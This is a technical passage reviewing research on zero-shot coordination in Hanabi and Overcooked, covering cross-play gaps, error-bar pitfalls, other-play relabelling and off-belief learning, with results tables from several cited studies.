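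Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked is "largely attributable to poor state coverage". This is clearly right for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrinks from 61 points to 8. But much of the gap remains in Counter Circuit, where it shrinks from 104 to 44, and in Coordination Ring, where it shrinks from 118 to 71. Some of the improvement in Coordination Ring also reflects better play in general rather than better play with strangers, since self-play scores rose substantially too. Still, cross-play scores in these two layouts are now about three quarters of the self-play scores, up from less than half, and no pairing fails completely any more.

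The control is imperfect because the training runs are no longer fully independent. All ten agents draw their starting positions from the same collection. If the saved positions favour one way of dividing up the kitchen, they could push all ten agents towards it, and some of the improvement would then come from a shared convention.

Gessler and colleagues then built six new kitchens in which conventions should matter. Each cook sees only the nearby squares, and only one cook can see which recipe the team has to make. The team loses points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative. The added positions helped much less in these kitchens. In four of them, the gap stayed about the same or shrank by less than a fifth (from 210 to 176 in one, and from 140 to 138 in another). It fell from 138 to 54 in the fifth, where cooks can learn the recipe by watching which ingredient their partner puts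 in the pot. In the sixth it fell from 220 to 142, but mainly because the agents had become worse at playing with themselves.

Recordings of the games support the numbers. Self-play agents had developed signals such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with partners they had not trained with, some kept delivering the wrong dish, as expected if they had misread a signal. Others stopped moving, which looks more like the breakdowns in the original game. Both kinds of failure evidently occur even in kitchens designed to isolate one of them.

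In a later experiment in the original Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that the cross-play gap closes as the entropy bonus rises. This result doesn't separate the causes any further, because agents that act more randomly in training both visit more positions and rely less on any particular code, and either effect could be responsible.

### Outliers and error bars

A few unusual agents can also produce a large average gap, as in the results for SAD with the auxiliary task. When Hu and colleagues left out the worst of the twelve agents, the cross-play average rose from 17.65 to 21.09, so that one agent accounts for more than half of the published gap. It takes part in 22 of the 132 pairings, counting each order of seats separately, and the two averages imply that it averaged only about half a point with the other eleven.

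This agent played very badly with all the others, even though it played almost perfectly with itself. The twelve self-play scores have a standard error of only 0.03, so all of them must be close to 24. For plain SAD, dropping the worst agent only raises the cross-play average from 2.52 to 3.02, so the failure there is general.

Wolski and colleagues found that in one version of their Yokai agents, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker players than the rest. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 18 of those include at least one of the three, so a minority of poor runs can dominate the average. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster instead of spreading evenly around a mean, which makes results from a handful of seeds unreliable.

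Forkel and colleagues also point out a problem with the error bars. In most papers, researchers pair every agent with every other and calculate the standard error as if each pairing were an independent measurement. The pairings aren't independent, because each agent appears in many of them. If one agent is hard to play with, all its pairings score lower.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the score of a pair depends only on how easy each agent is to play with:

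$$M_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average and $u_i$ varies from agent to agent with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over all pairings of $S$ agents is then

$$\overline{XP} = \mu + \frac{2}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} u_i \qquad\text{with variance}\qquad \frac{4\sigma^2}{S}$$

The uncertainty shrinks with the number of agents, $S$, not the number of pairings, $S(S-1)$. In this model, the usual calculation gives a standard error about five times too small for twelve agents and more than three times too small for four. This is an extreme case, and the understatement is smaller if scores also depend on how well two particular agents match.

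Even so, the main SAD result is reliable. Hu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.34 for the average of 2.52, and an error five times larger would still be small compared with the gap of more than 21 points. The two-player IPPO result is less certain because it rests on four agents, and its standard error could really be about 6 rather than 1.89, compared with a gap of 9 points. The gaps for three, four and five players all exceed 20 points and are much harder to dismiss.

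Forkel and colleagues propose using each training run in only one pair. For a two-player game, this means training 20 agents to get ten independent pairs. They used the ordinary calculation for their own table of Hanabi results because one run takes more than 40 hours with two players and more than 100 with five. Wolski and colleagues adopted the new method, partly to keep weak seeds from taking part in too many pairings. However, random pairing gives weak seeds the same weight on average, so the method corrects the error bar but not the average, which was already unbiased.

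### What explains the Hanabi scores

Neither poor play nor a lack of memory can explain the SAD results. Every SAD agent scores close to 24 with its own copy, and all twelve have recurrent networks, as do the IPPO agents in the table. Rainbow's network, by contrast, keeps no record of the game beyond the last action. The effect of a short memory on compatibility is also unclear. Bard and colleagues suggest that a short memory makes separate runs more alike because fewer strategies are possible. But Forkel and colleagues found that IPPO agents that saw only the latest observation needed a much larger entropy bonus before they became compatible, and suggest that these agents have to rely on very specialized conventions to communicate at all.

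The remaining explanations are incompatible conventions and unfamiliar positions, and there is good evidence that the conventions differ. Hu and colleagues computed their matrices from self-play games, in which each agent is in the kind of position it trained on. So unfamiliarity can't explain why, after the same hint, one agent discards its first card and another plays its second.

The size of the losses is further evidence for the same conclusion. Canaan and colleagues paired simple hand-written players that mostly go by the literal content of hints. Excluding one player that moves at random and one designed to play badly, pairs of different players averaged between 11.8 and 17.2 points. Two SAD agents that merely missed the hidden meanings in each other's hints might score about the same. Their cross-play average of 2.52 suggests that the hints actively mislead them. But a network that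 behaves erratically in unfamiliar positions could lose just as many points, so this argument is weaker than the one from the matrices.

Yu and colleagues looked at the question across many pairs. They trained ten agents with each of three methods and tried all 900 combinations. For each one they measured how often the new partner chose the same action that the agent's training partner would have chosen:

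$$S_\pi(\pi_o, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, \pi_o)}\big[\pi_o(\tau) = \pi_p(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi_p$ its training partner and $\pi_o$ the new partner. The average is over the situations that arise when $\pi$ and $\pi_o$ play together. All the agents had trained with copies of themselves, so $\pi_p$ is the same as $\pi$, and the formula measures how much the new partner plays like the agent. The correlation between this similarity and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the method. In 30 of the 900 combinations, an agent plays with its own copy, which must raise the correlation a little.

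So agents do well with partners who act as they would. Shared conventions would explain this, but so would mere brittleness, because a partner who acts differently both sends different signals and takes the game into unfamiliar positions.

Yu and colleagues also trained agents for 400 rounds of ordinary self-play, then for another 100 rounds in which they replaced 20% of the partner's moves with random ones. The average cross-play score rose from 7.70 to 11.38 for one method and from 13.55 to 15.72 for another. For SAD it rose only from 14.12 to 14.70, well within the margin of error. Random moves don't teach an agent anyone else's conventions, so the gains could mean that part of the Hanabi gap comes from brittleness. They could equally mean that the agents came to trust hints less because their partner had become less reliable. Yu and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind,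 in which more varied partners keep the agents from forming special agreements.

None of these Hanabi experiments includes a control like the one Gessler and colleagues used in Overcooked, so we can't tell from them how many of the lost points are due to each cause. The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because one misread hint can lead to a position that neither agent has ever seen, and the mistakes that follow may have nothing to do with conventions.

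Copying the Overcooked control wouldn't fully solve this, because a mid-game Hanabi position includes the hints players have already given, while a position in the original Overcooked is just an arrangement of cooks and food. An agent that started practising from positions in other agents' games would see those agents' hints and could learn something about how to read them. If the gap then shrank, it would be unclear whether the agent had become less brittle or had learned more about other agents' codes. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) doesn't rely on cross-play scores and instead compares how often the cards agents play actually fail with how often they should fail according to the literal information.

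## Other-play: training with a relabelled copy

If incompatible conventions cause much of the cross-play gap, one remedy is to stop agents from forming them. Hu and colleagues designed other-play to do this. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy plays under a random relabelling of the game, so any meaning the agent has attached to a particular colour or lever is useless with its partner.

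### The two objectives

Self-play looks for the team with the highest average score. Other-play looks for the team with the highest average score after a random relabelling of one member:

$$\text{Self-play:}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

$$\text{Other-play:}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

As before, $J$ is the average score of the two players, and $\arg\max$ gives the team $\pi$ that maximizes the expression after it. $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules unchanged. $\phi$ is drawn uniformly at random from this set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy translated into the new labels.

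For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways of relabelling the five colours. One of these leaves every colour unchanged, so the average still includes a partner with exactly the agent's own colour code, but with a weight of only 1/120.

The cat/dog game shows how relabelling affects a code. In the version where revealing the pet deducts 3 points, a pair that uses the free signals as a code scores 10 when the partner has the original labels and −10 when "cat" and "dog" are swapped. If the labels are swapped half the time, the code averages 0. Bailing out earns 1. Revealing the pet earns 10 − 3 = 7 either way, because a partner with swapped labels applies the swap both when it sees the pet and when it guesses. Revealing the pet is therefore the best strategy under other-play, whereas the code is best under self-play.

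### The algorithm

In practice, other-play needs only a translation layer between the game and the network. Each practice game goes like this:

- Draw a symmetry at random for each player, separately, and keep it for the whole game.
- Translate everything a player observes into that player's labels before it reaches the network.
- Translate the action the network chooses back into the game's real labels and carry it out.
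- Update the network from the result with any ordinary learning method.

Suppose a player holds a green card. Its partner's labelling shows green as red, so the partner's network sees a red card and chooses the hint "red". In the real game this hint is "green", which the first player's labelling turns into "yellow" before it reaches that player's network. The colours will match up differently in the next game, so the network can't learn that its partner's "red" means "play your newest card". It can still follow the game, because each player's labels stay the same throughout a game and apply to the stacks as well as the hints.

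The two players must have different labellings. By the previous proof about relabelled pairs, if they shared one, the team's score would be the same as without relabelling, and other-play would reduce to self-play. Shuffling the colours of each practice deck would therefore not be enough, because it relabels the cards in the same way for both players.

### The lever that self-play never chooses

In the variant of the lever game mentioned earlier, nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate training runs match one time in nine and score about 0.11 points on average.

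Other-play treats the nine levers as interchangeable, since swapping any of them leaves the game unchanged. The 0.9 lever has no counterpart, so every relabelling leaves it where it is. If the players choose it with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the other-play objective is

$$J_{OP} = 0.9\,pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{9}$$

The relabelling shuffles the nine levers, so the second term is the same however a player divides its choices among them. The maximum is 0.9, at $p = q = 1$. The odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12, since guessing among the others earns 0.11.

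Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents from 30 seeds coordinated on the 0.9 lever, both in training and with strangers. They note that this is the only lever a method designed to maximize a team's own score would never pick. Treutlein and colleagues compare this with ad hoc teamwork, where an agent trained to do its best with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the other nine levers, because its partners use those. The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner has also reasoned about meeting a stranger.

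### Why it is the best common choice

The argument that other-play is the best method for two designers to agree on starts from the formula for relabelled pairs: relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score. We can therefore apply a second random symmetry, $\phi_1$, to the whole team:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\, J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2)))$$

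One symmetry followed by another is again a symmetry. If $\phi_2$ is equally likely to be any of them, then so is the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, whatever $\phi_1$ happens to be. We can replace the combination by a single random symmetry:

$$= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))$$

The last line is the average score of two players who have each chosen their labels independently. Two designers are in this position when they agree on a learning method but have no common names for the colours or levers. Without such names, a method that can produce a given policy is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of it. The other-play objective is therefore the score the designers can expect if their methods produce the same policy up to relabelling, and other-play picks the policy that maximises this score. Hu and colleagues conclude that no other method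 does better if both designers use it, and that neither designer gains by switching methods while the other uses other-play.

The conclusion assumes that the designers know all the relevant symmetries, that training finds the maximum, and that there is only one maximum apart from relabelled versions of it. The last assumption is false in some games.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards are playable. Each row again summarizes twelve agents with four network architectures.

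| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raises the cross-play score of plain SAD by almost 13 points. The auxiliary task alone scores slightly higher than other-play alone, and combining the two scores highest. These figures date from 2020, and later methods have improved on them.

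Network size also affected cross-play scores. With other-play but no auxiliary task, the three agents with the simplest architecture played together almost perfectly. Scores fell as the networks became more complicated and different strategies appeared. Larger networks can presumably learn more conventions that the relabelling doesn't prevent.

In the lever game, other-play agents give up a tenth of a point with their own partners to be compatible with strangers. In Hanabi they give up almost nothing (0.04 points for plain SAD), so SAD agents didn't need private colour codes to play well with their copies. They learned the codes because ordinary self-play made them reliable, and when the codes stopped working, the agents found other ways to score nearly as much. Hu and colleagues report that an other-play agent tends to use colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down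 a card's identity together with a later rank hint. Experienced human players don't usually play this way, but they can easily understand it.

### A test with 20 people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that an easy or difficult deck would not favour either agent.

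| Partner | Average score | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play agent | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |

The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. A difference this one-sided would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004), but each agent played only 20 games, and Hu and colleagues call the numbers preliminary.

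The self-play agent was the one mentioned earlier that scored well with agents from other seeds. Playing well with agents trained by the same method evidently didn't prepare it to play with people.

### Codes that survive relabelling

Relabelling the colours can't disrupt a convention that treats all colours alike. Hu and colleagues found that the worst partner for their best SAD agent trained with other-play used such a convention, in which a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card". A relabelling may turn a red hint into a blue one, but the relabelled copy still receives a colour hint and plays its fifth card. The convention therefore scores as well under the other-play objective as in self-play. It fails only with a partner that has learned a different convention, such as "a colour hint means keep this card".

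*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes another example. Its other-play agents nearly always point out a playable card by its rank. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the stack and the partner has just drawn the red 3, the agent hints "3". The partner plays the card without knowing its colour, because it takes a rank hint to mean that the card is playable. Permuting the colours does not affect this convention.

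Cui and colleagues then tested other-play agents with two partners that use different conventions. They produced the first by rewarding an agent for colour hints early in training, so that it learned to point out playable cards by colour. The second imitates people and was trained on 208,974 games from an online gaming site.

| Partner of the other-play agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Other-play agents from other seeds | 21.77 |
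| Agent that prefers colour hints | 4.05 |
| Agent that imitates people | 8.55 |

The score of 8.55 is well below the 15.75 points the club members scored. The two tests used different agents and partners. They also had different scoring rules, since a team that lost its third life kept its points in the earlier test but lost them all in this one.

These conventions also limit what we can infer from other-play about an agent's stored knowledge. The training partner is still a copy of the agent, so the agent can learn and use any of the copy's habits that don't depend on arbitrary labels, just as it would in self-play. Only the copy's choice of labels has become unreliable. The improvement in cross-play therefore shows that SAD agents had been relying on those labels, but it doesn't show how the networks stored them. A network that had merely learned suitable responses to its partner's hints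 would lose its colour code under other-play, and so would a network that predicted its partner's moves using a model of its own policy, because its predictions about the colours would no longer be right.

### More than one best policy

The proof that other-play is the best common choice assumes that all the policies it might produce are relabelled versions of each other. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other chose in the first.

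In the first round the players can only guess, so they average 0. If they happened to match, they can match again for certain, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they didn't match, Treutlein and colleagues have them guess again. They count swapping the players as a symmetry, which rules out a solution such as "the first player switches and the second stays". The players match in the first round half the time, so the second round adds or subtracts half a point on average:

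| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent repeats** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Agent switches** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Repeating and switching are both optimal under other-play. No relabelling turns one into the other, because a relabelling applies to both rounds, so a player who repeats a lever still repeats it under its new name. When Treutlein and colleagues trained other-play agents on this game, they got both policies about equally often. Two agents from different runs therefore average about 0 points together, although each earns 0.5 with its own partner. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem could explain the gap of more than 8 points that remained between self-play and cross-play for plain SAD with other-play. The gap would then come from the objective rather than the training.

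Treutlein and colleagues repaired other-play by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several other-play teams, computes a number for each from the way it plays, and keeps the team with the highest number. All designers compute the numbers with the same network, which has fixed random weights, and the calculation ignores labels. When each designer chose from 32 teams, agents from separate runs became almost fully compatible. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is the best solution when designers share a method but no labels.

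However, they don't recommend letting designers agree on an arbitrary ranking of policies, because that ranking would itself be an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude. They therefore proposed the stricter rule that designers may share only high-level ideas. A preference for simple policies might qualify, and would favour repeating over switching.

Sometimes none of the optimal policies is sensible. Treutlein and colleagues constructed a variant of the game in which the first player has an unrelated extra task at the end. This makes the players distinguishable, so other-play can learn a policy in which one particular player switches levers after a mismatch and the other stays. Nothing about the extra task suggests which player should switch. Strangers would do better to choose at random again, but that policy scores lower under the other-play objective,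 so other-play doesn't learn it and tie-breaking can't select it.

### Finding the symmetries

Hu and colleagues gave their algorithm the relabellings to use. These are easy to specify for the colours in Hanabi, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that finding a game's symmetries is, in general, as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and links are identical except for the names of their points. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case.

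A designer can also miss a symmetry or overlook labels that agents can use. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues applied other-play by swapping the two possible recipe ingredients, and in one kitchen the agents averaged 47 points in cross-play. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents in this set-up also form conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen. When they gave each agent a view centred on itself, which makes fixed positions harder to identify, agents trained with other-play averaged 117 points. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the 70-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of changing the view.

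Another approach is to learn relabellings from the agents. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a relabelling turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game. These policies occasionally take inferior actions, so that the relabelling must also make sense in unusual positions. In one example, two players score the same total by matching on either of two actions, but the game continues differently after each. Swapping the actions changes the rules, so it isn't an ordinary symmetry, but it turns one optimal policy into the other.

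In Muglich and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, each simulated designer first trains six self-play agents. The designer then swaps two actions and, with the agents' weights fixed, trains a network to relabel the observations so that the agents still score as highly as possible. The designer does this for 64 random swaps and uses the eleven relabellings that best preserve the score for other-play. Unlike permutations of the colours, these swaps can exchange a colour hint for a rank hint.

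Muglich and colleagues compared the result with ordinary other-play, using independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO) to train five agents in each group.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The colour permutations recover less than 5 of the 20 points that IPPO agents lose with strangers, whereas the learned relabellings recover more than 17. This suggests that most of the IPPO agents' harmful conventions don't depend on particular colours. The same 120 permutations recover more than half of the SAD agents' losses, so those agents' harmful conventions seem to depend more on colour.

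The learned relabellings were much less successful in *OvercookedV2*. In the kitchen that Muglich and colleagues tested, the relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores nearly closed, mostly because the agents played much worse with their own partners.

Learned relabellings don't solve the two-lever game either, as Muglich and colleagues acknowledge. Their method still only renames actions and observations, and no renaming turns "repeat" into "switch". With three levers the problem disappears. Players who matched in the first round repeat, because if both switched they could end up on different levers. Players who didn't match both choose the one lever that neither has used.

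### Partners from other methods and other code

Other-play assumes that the partner's designer also uses other-play. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine learning methods, including agents trained by Hu and colleagues, and had every pairing play 2,500 games. They also proposed a method, Any-Play, that prepares an agent for a variety of partners.

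During Any-Play training, one agent receives a random number at the start of each game, and the team earns a bonus if the other agent works out the number from its partner's play. The first agent therefore develops a range of recognizable styles, and the second learns to play well with all of them. Only the second agent takes part in the final tests. The table shows three versions of SAD with the auxiliary task. The last column covers partners from three methods, including plain SAD, that weren't designed for playing with strangers.

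| Method | With agents from the same method | With agents from other methods | With agents not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| With other-play added | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| With Any-Play added | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Here, other-play improves compatibility between agents trained with the same method by more than 4 points and makes no difference with agents trained by other methods. Any-Play does a little better with unfamiliar methods, but its score of 7.4 points is still poor, and it loses 1.6 points in self-play. The averages also depend on which agents are in the collection. Lucas and Allen note that most of theirs are based on SAD or a closely related method.

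They also cite an experiment by Siu and colleagues in which people played Hanabi with a learning agent that had state-of-the-art cross-play scores. The players reacted badly to it and strongly preferred a partner not optimized for cross-play.

Designers who agree on other-play still have to write their own programs, but the Yokai comparison mentioned earlier suggests that differences between those programs do little harm. Agents scored only 0.04 points less across versions than within them, which is well within the margin of error. However, Wolski and colleagues discarded half of their 22 original versions because the agents averaged less than 5 points in self-play, so the result applies to designers who check that their agents can play before pairing them with unfamiliar partners. All the versions also used IPPO as the underlying learning method.

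### When there is nothing left to agree on

In some games, other-play removes every means of coordination. Benintendi and colleagues use one in which two players must pick the same card out of five. The players can point at cards for seven steps before making a final, private choice, but they don't see each other's pointing. Self-play agents always match their own copies by settling on a particular colour or position, but match strangers only at chance level. Other-play shuffles both colours and positions, so its agents can't do better than chance even with their own copies.

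Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, shows agents what their partner is attending to, much as people in this situation might watch where their partner is looking. Each agent's network has an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step. The program translates the map into the agent's own labels, so attention to a card always appears on that same card. An additional training objective encourages agents to attend to relevant objects and to those their partner will attend to next.

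With MATE, agents picked the same card 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers. In the *OvercookedV2* kitchen, MATE's cross-play average was 132, compared with 117 for other-play, though the other-play figure is uncertain by about 11 points. MATE agents have an advantage in these comparisons because they can see something about their partner that the other agents can't. MATE also requires a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues haven't tested the method with people.

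They also tested the method in the card game with parts removed. Without the partner's attention map, agents did no better than with other-play alone. Without the relabelling, agents matched their training partners every time but strangers only at chance level. These agents could still see where a partner was attending, but relying on a fixed colour or position had worked just as well in training.

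## Off-belief learning and the measurement of conventions

Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels, but it doesn't remove conventions that treat all colours alike. Off-belief learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues introduced a year later, trains an agent to interpret every past move as if a fixed policy, known in advance, had made it. The agent therefore can't benefit from any private meaning that its training partner has attached to a hint.

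### One policy for the past and another for the future

In self-play, a single policy determines both what a partner's earlier moves imply about the hidden cards, through Bayes' rule, and how both players will act for the rest of the game. OBL uses a different policy for each. It interprets past moves as if a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ had made them, while the policy in training, $\pi_1$, determines all future moves by the agent and its partner.

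Let $\tau^i$ be everything player $i$ has observed so far, and let $\tau$ be a complete history of the game, including the cards that player can't see. The agent's belief is the probability of each complete history if everyone had been following the base policy:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$$

The value of an action is an average over this belief:

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}}\big[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]$$

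Here $s$ is the current state in history $\tau$, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $\tau'$ is the history after the action. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the average number of points the players will still score if they all follow $\pi_1$ from then on. The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$. At a low temperature $\lambda$, it nearly always takes the best action, and it splits its choices evenly between equally good ones.

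Hu and colleagues prove that a base policy and temperature determine exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The value of the last move depends only on the rewards and on the belief, which the base policy fixes. This settles the last choice, which settles the one before it, and so on back to the first. The argument doesn't work for self-play, because the belief at the last move depends on how the players chose their earlier moves, and those choices depend on how the players will respond later. This circularity allows both codes in the cat/dog game to be solutions. With OBL, two designers who agree on a base policy and a temperature should arrive at the same policy whatever seeds they use.

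The proof covers only games in which players move one at a time. In the lever game both players choose at once, so there is no past move to reinterpret, and OBL is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the two choices in order and hiding the first from the second player, who then assumes that the first player followed the base policy. The solution is then unique, but it can be a bad one. In the version with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, if the base policy chooses at random, the second player expects 0.1 points from each 1-point lever and 0.09 from the other. At a low temperature it therefore picks one of the nine 1-point levers at random. The first player can do no better than to pick among the same nine at random, so they match one time in nine, whereas other-play agents earn 0.9 every time.

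OBL is more useful when players have hidden information to pass on. If the base policy ignores the players' cards, it gives a particular hint with the same probability whatever the hidden cards are. That probability cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the belief contains only what the rules guarantee, such as that a hinted card is green. Hu and colleagues call this the grounded belief. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, OBL with such a base policy produces the optimal grounded policy, which is the best way to play for agents that read past moves only for their literal content.

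### The cat/dog game without a code

In the version of the cat/dog game with a 3-point penalty for revealing the pet, a base policy that chooses every action at random is as likely to signal "on" for a dog as for a cat. If Alice follows this policy, her signal gives Bob no information about the pet, so his best choice is to bail out. If she reveals the pet, Bob guesses correctly.

Alice's values follow from these replies:

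| Alice's action | Bob's reply | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Signal "on" or "off" | Bails out | 1 |
| Reveal the pet | Guesses correctly | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Bail out | None | 1 |

Alice reveals the pet and the team earns 7 points. Even if she happened to signal "on" mostly for cats during training, Bob's learning target would still be computed as if "on" were uninformative. He would never learn to guess "cat", so Alice would gain nothing by signalling more consistently, and her accidental preference couldn't grow into a code.

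In Hu and colleagues' original version, where revealing the pet loses 5 points, all the level-1 OBL agents learned to reveal it. They scored 5 with both their own partners and those from other runs. Hu and colleagues also tried an older approach, cognitive hierarchies, in which a first-level agent learns the best response to a partner who acts at random throughout the game. An Alice trained this way bails out, since a random Bob would often guess wrong even after seeing the pet. Communicating literal facts only helps if the partner will act sensibly on them, which is why OBL uses the base policy for past moves but not for future ones.

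### Learning from fictitious hands

Hanabi has far too many positions to solve backwards from the end, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to supply the belief. Training then works as follows:

- Train the belief network on games played by the base policy. From what a player has observed, it predicts that player's own hand, one card at a time.
- Let the policy in training play practice games with a copy of itself. At each turn, sample a hand that the player might be holding if the base policy had made all the earlier moves.
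- Carry out the player's chosen action in the real game, and also in a fictitious version of the game where the player holds the sampled hand.
- In the fictitious game, let the partner reply with the current policy.
- Use the fictitious game, not the real one, to calculate the learning target.

For a game in which the players take turns, the target is

$$G' = r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'_{t+2})$$

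The first two terms are the rewards for the player's action and the partner's reply in the fictitious game. The last term is the estimated value of the player's best action on its next turn in that game.

Suppose a partner has hinted "green" at a card, and 30% of the green cards it could be are playable. In self-play, if the partner tends to give this hint only for playable cards, the agent learns to play the hinted card. In OBL, the fictitious game replaces the card with a random green card that fits the literal information. Playing that card fails 70% of the time, however reliable the partner's hints are in the real game, so the agent learns not to play the hinted card yet.

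Hu and colleagues note that ordinary self-play agents would develop conventions even if they received the grounded probabilities as an extra input, because their rewards would still come from real games. Those probabilities would also lose their original meaning.

Policies trained with off-belief learning do seem to be grounded. A level-1 agent knows both the colour and rank of the card in more than 60% of its plays. It knows only the rank in roughly another 28%, and when Hu and colleagues inspected such plays, the cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

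The belief network is a weak point because it learns from the base policy's games but is then used during training in games played by a different and usually better policy. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, where a network trained only on the short games of random players is applied to much longer ones. With one sampled hand per turn, the hand was consistent with the known hints only 83% of the time. Training the belief network partly on positions from the new policy's games raised the figure above 99.5%.

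### A ladder of policies

Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each level's policy as the base policy for the next. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. For example, if the partner passes up a move that would normally be useful, the agent can infer that the partner has seen something that makes it a bad idea.

They trained five agents at each level, each from a different random seed, and tested them with copies of themselves, with one another and with three unfamiliar partners. The partners were an other-play agent, which hints by rank, and the colour-hint and human-imitation agents from the earlier tests of other-play.

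| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hint agent | With colour-hint agent | With imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |

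The score of 20.92 measures how well a team can play Hanabi using only literal information. By level 4 the agents score about as well as other-play agents in self-play and 2 points better in cross-play. Agents trained with a high entropy bonus have since matched these results. Other-play agents do better than off-belief agents only when paired with the rank-hint agent, which is one of the five other-play agents in the comparison.

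The difference is larger with three players, where level-4 OBL agents average 23.02 points in cross-play and other-play agents average 17.36. When paired with the agent that imitates people, the best OBL agents, from level 2, score 14.09, compared with 12.18 for other-play. The imitation agent scores only 17.46 with copies of itself, so neither method had much room to do better.

Hu and colleagues also prove that a new level can't score lower in self-play than its base policy, apart from a small loss that disappears at low temperatures. The measured self-play gains from one level to the next are 2.49, 0.52 and 0.17 points.

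The cross-play gap grows a little at each level too, from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. Each level has a unique solution, so in theory there should be no gap, but training errors can accumulate. The cat/dog game is an extreme case. A level-1 Alice reveals the pet, so she hardly ever uses the light. The level-2 agents therefore have very few examples of what the light means, and these may by chance include more cats than dogs. Hu and colleagues found that agents began to diverge between runs at the higher levels of this game, and they suggest that a higher temperature or stronger regularization would help.

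### What the three points measure

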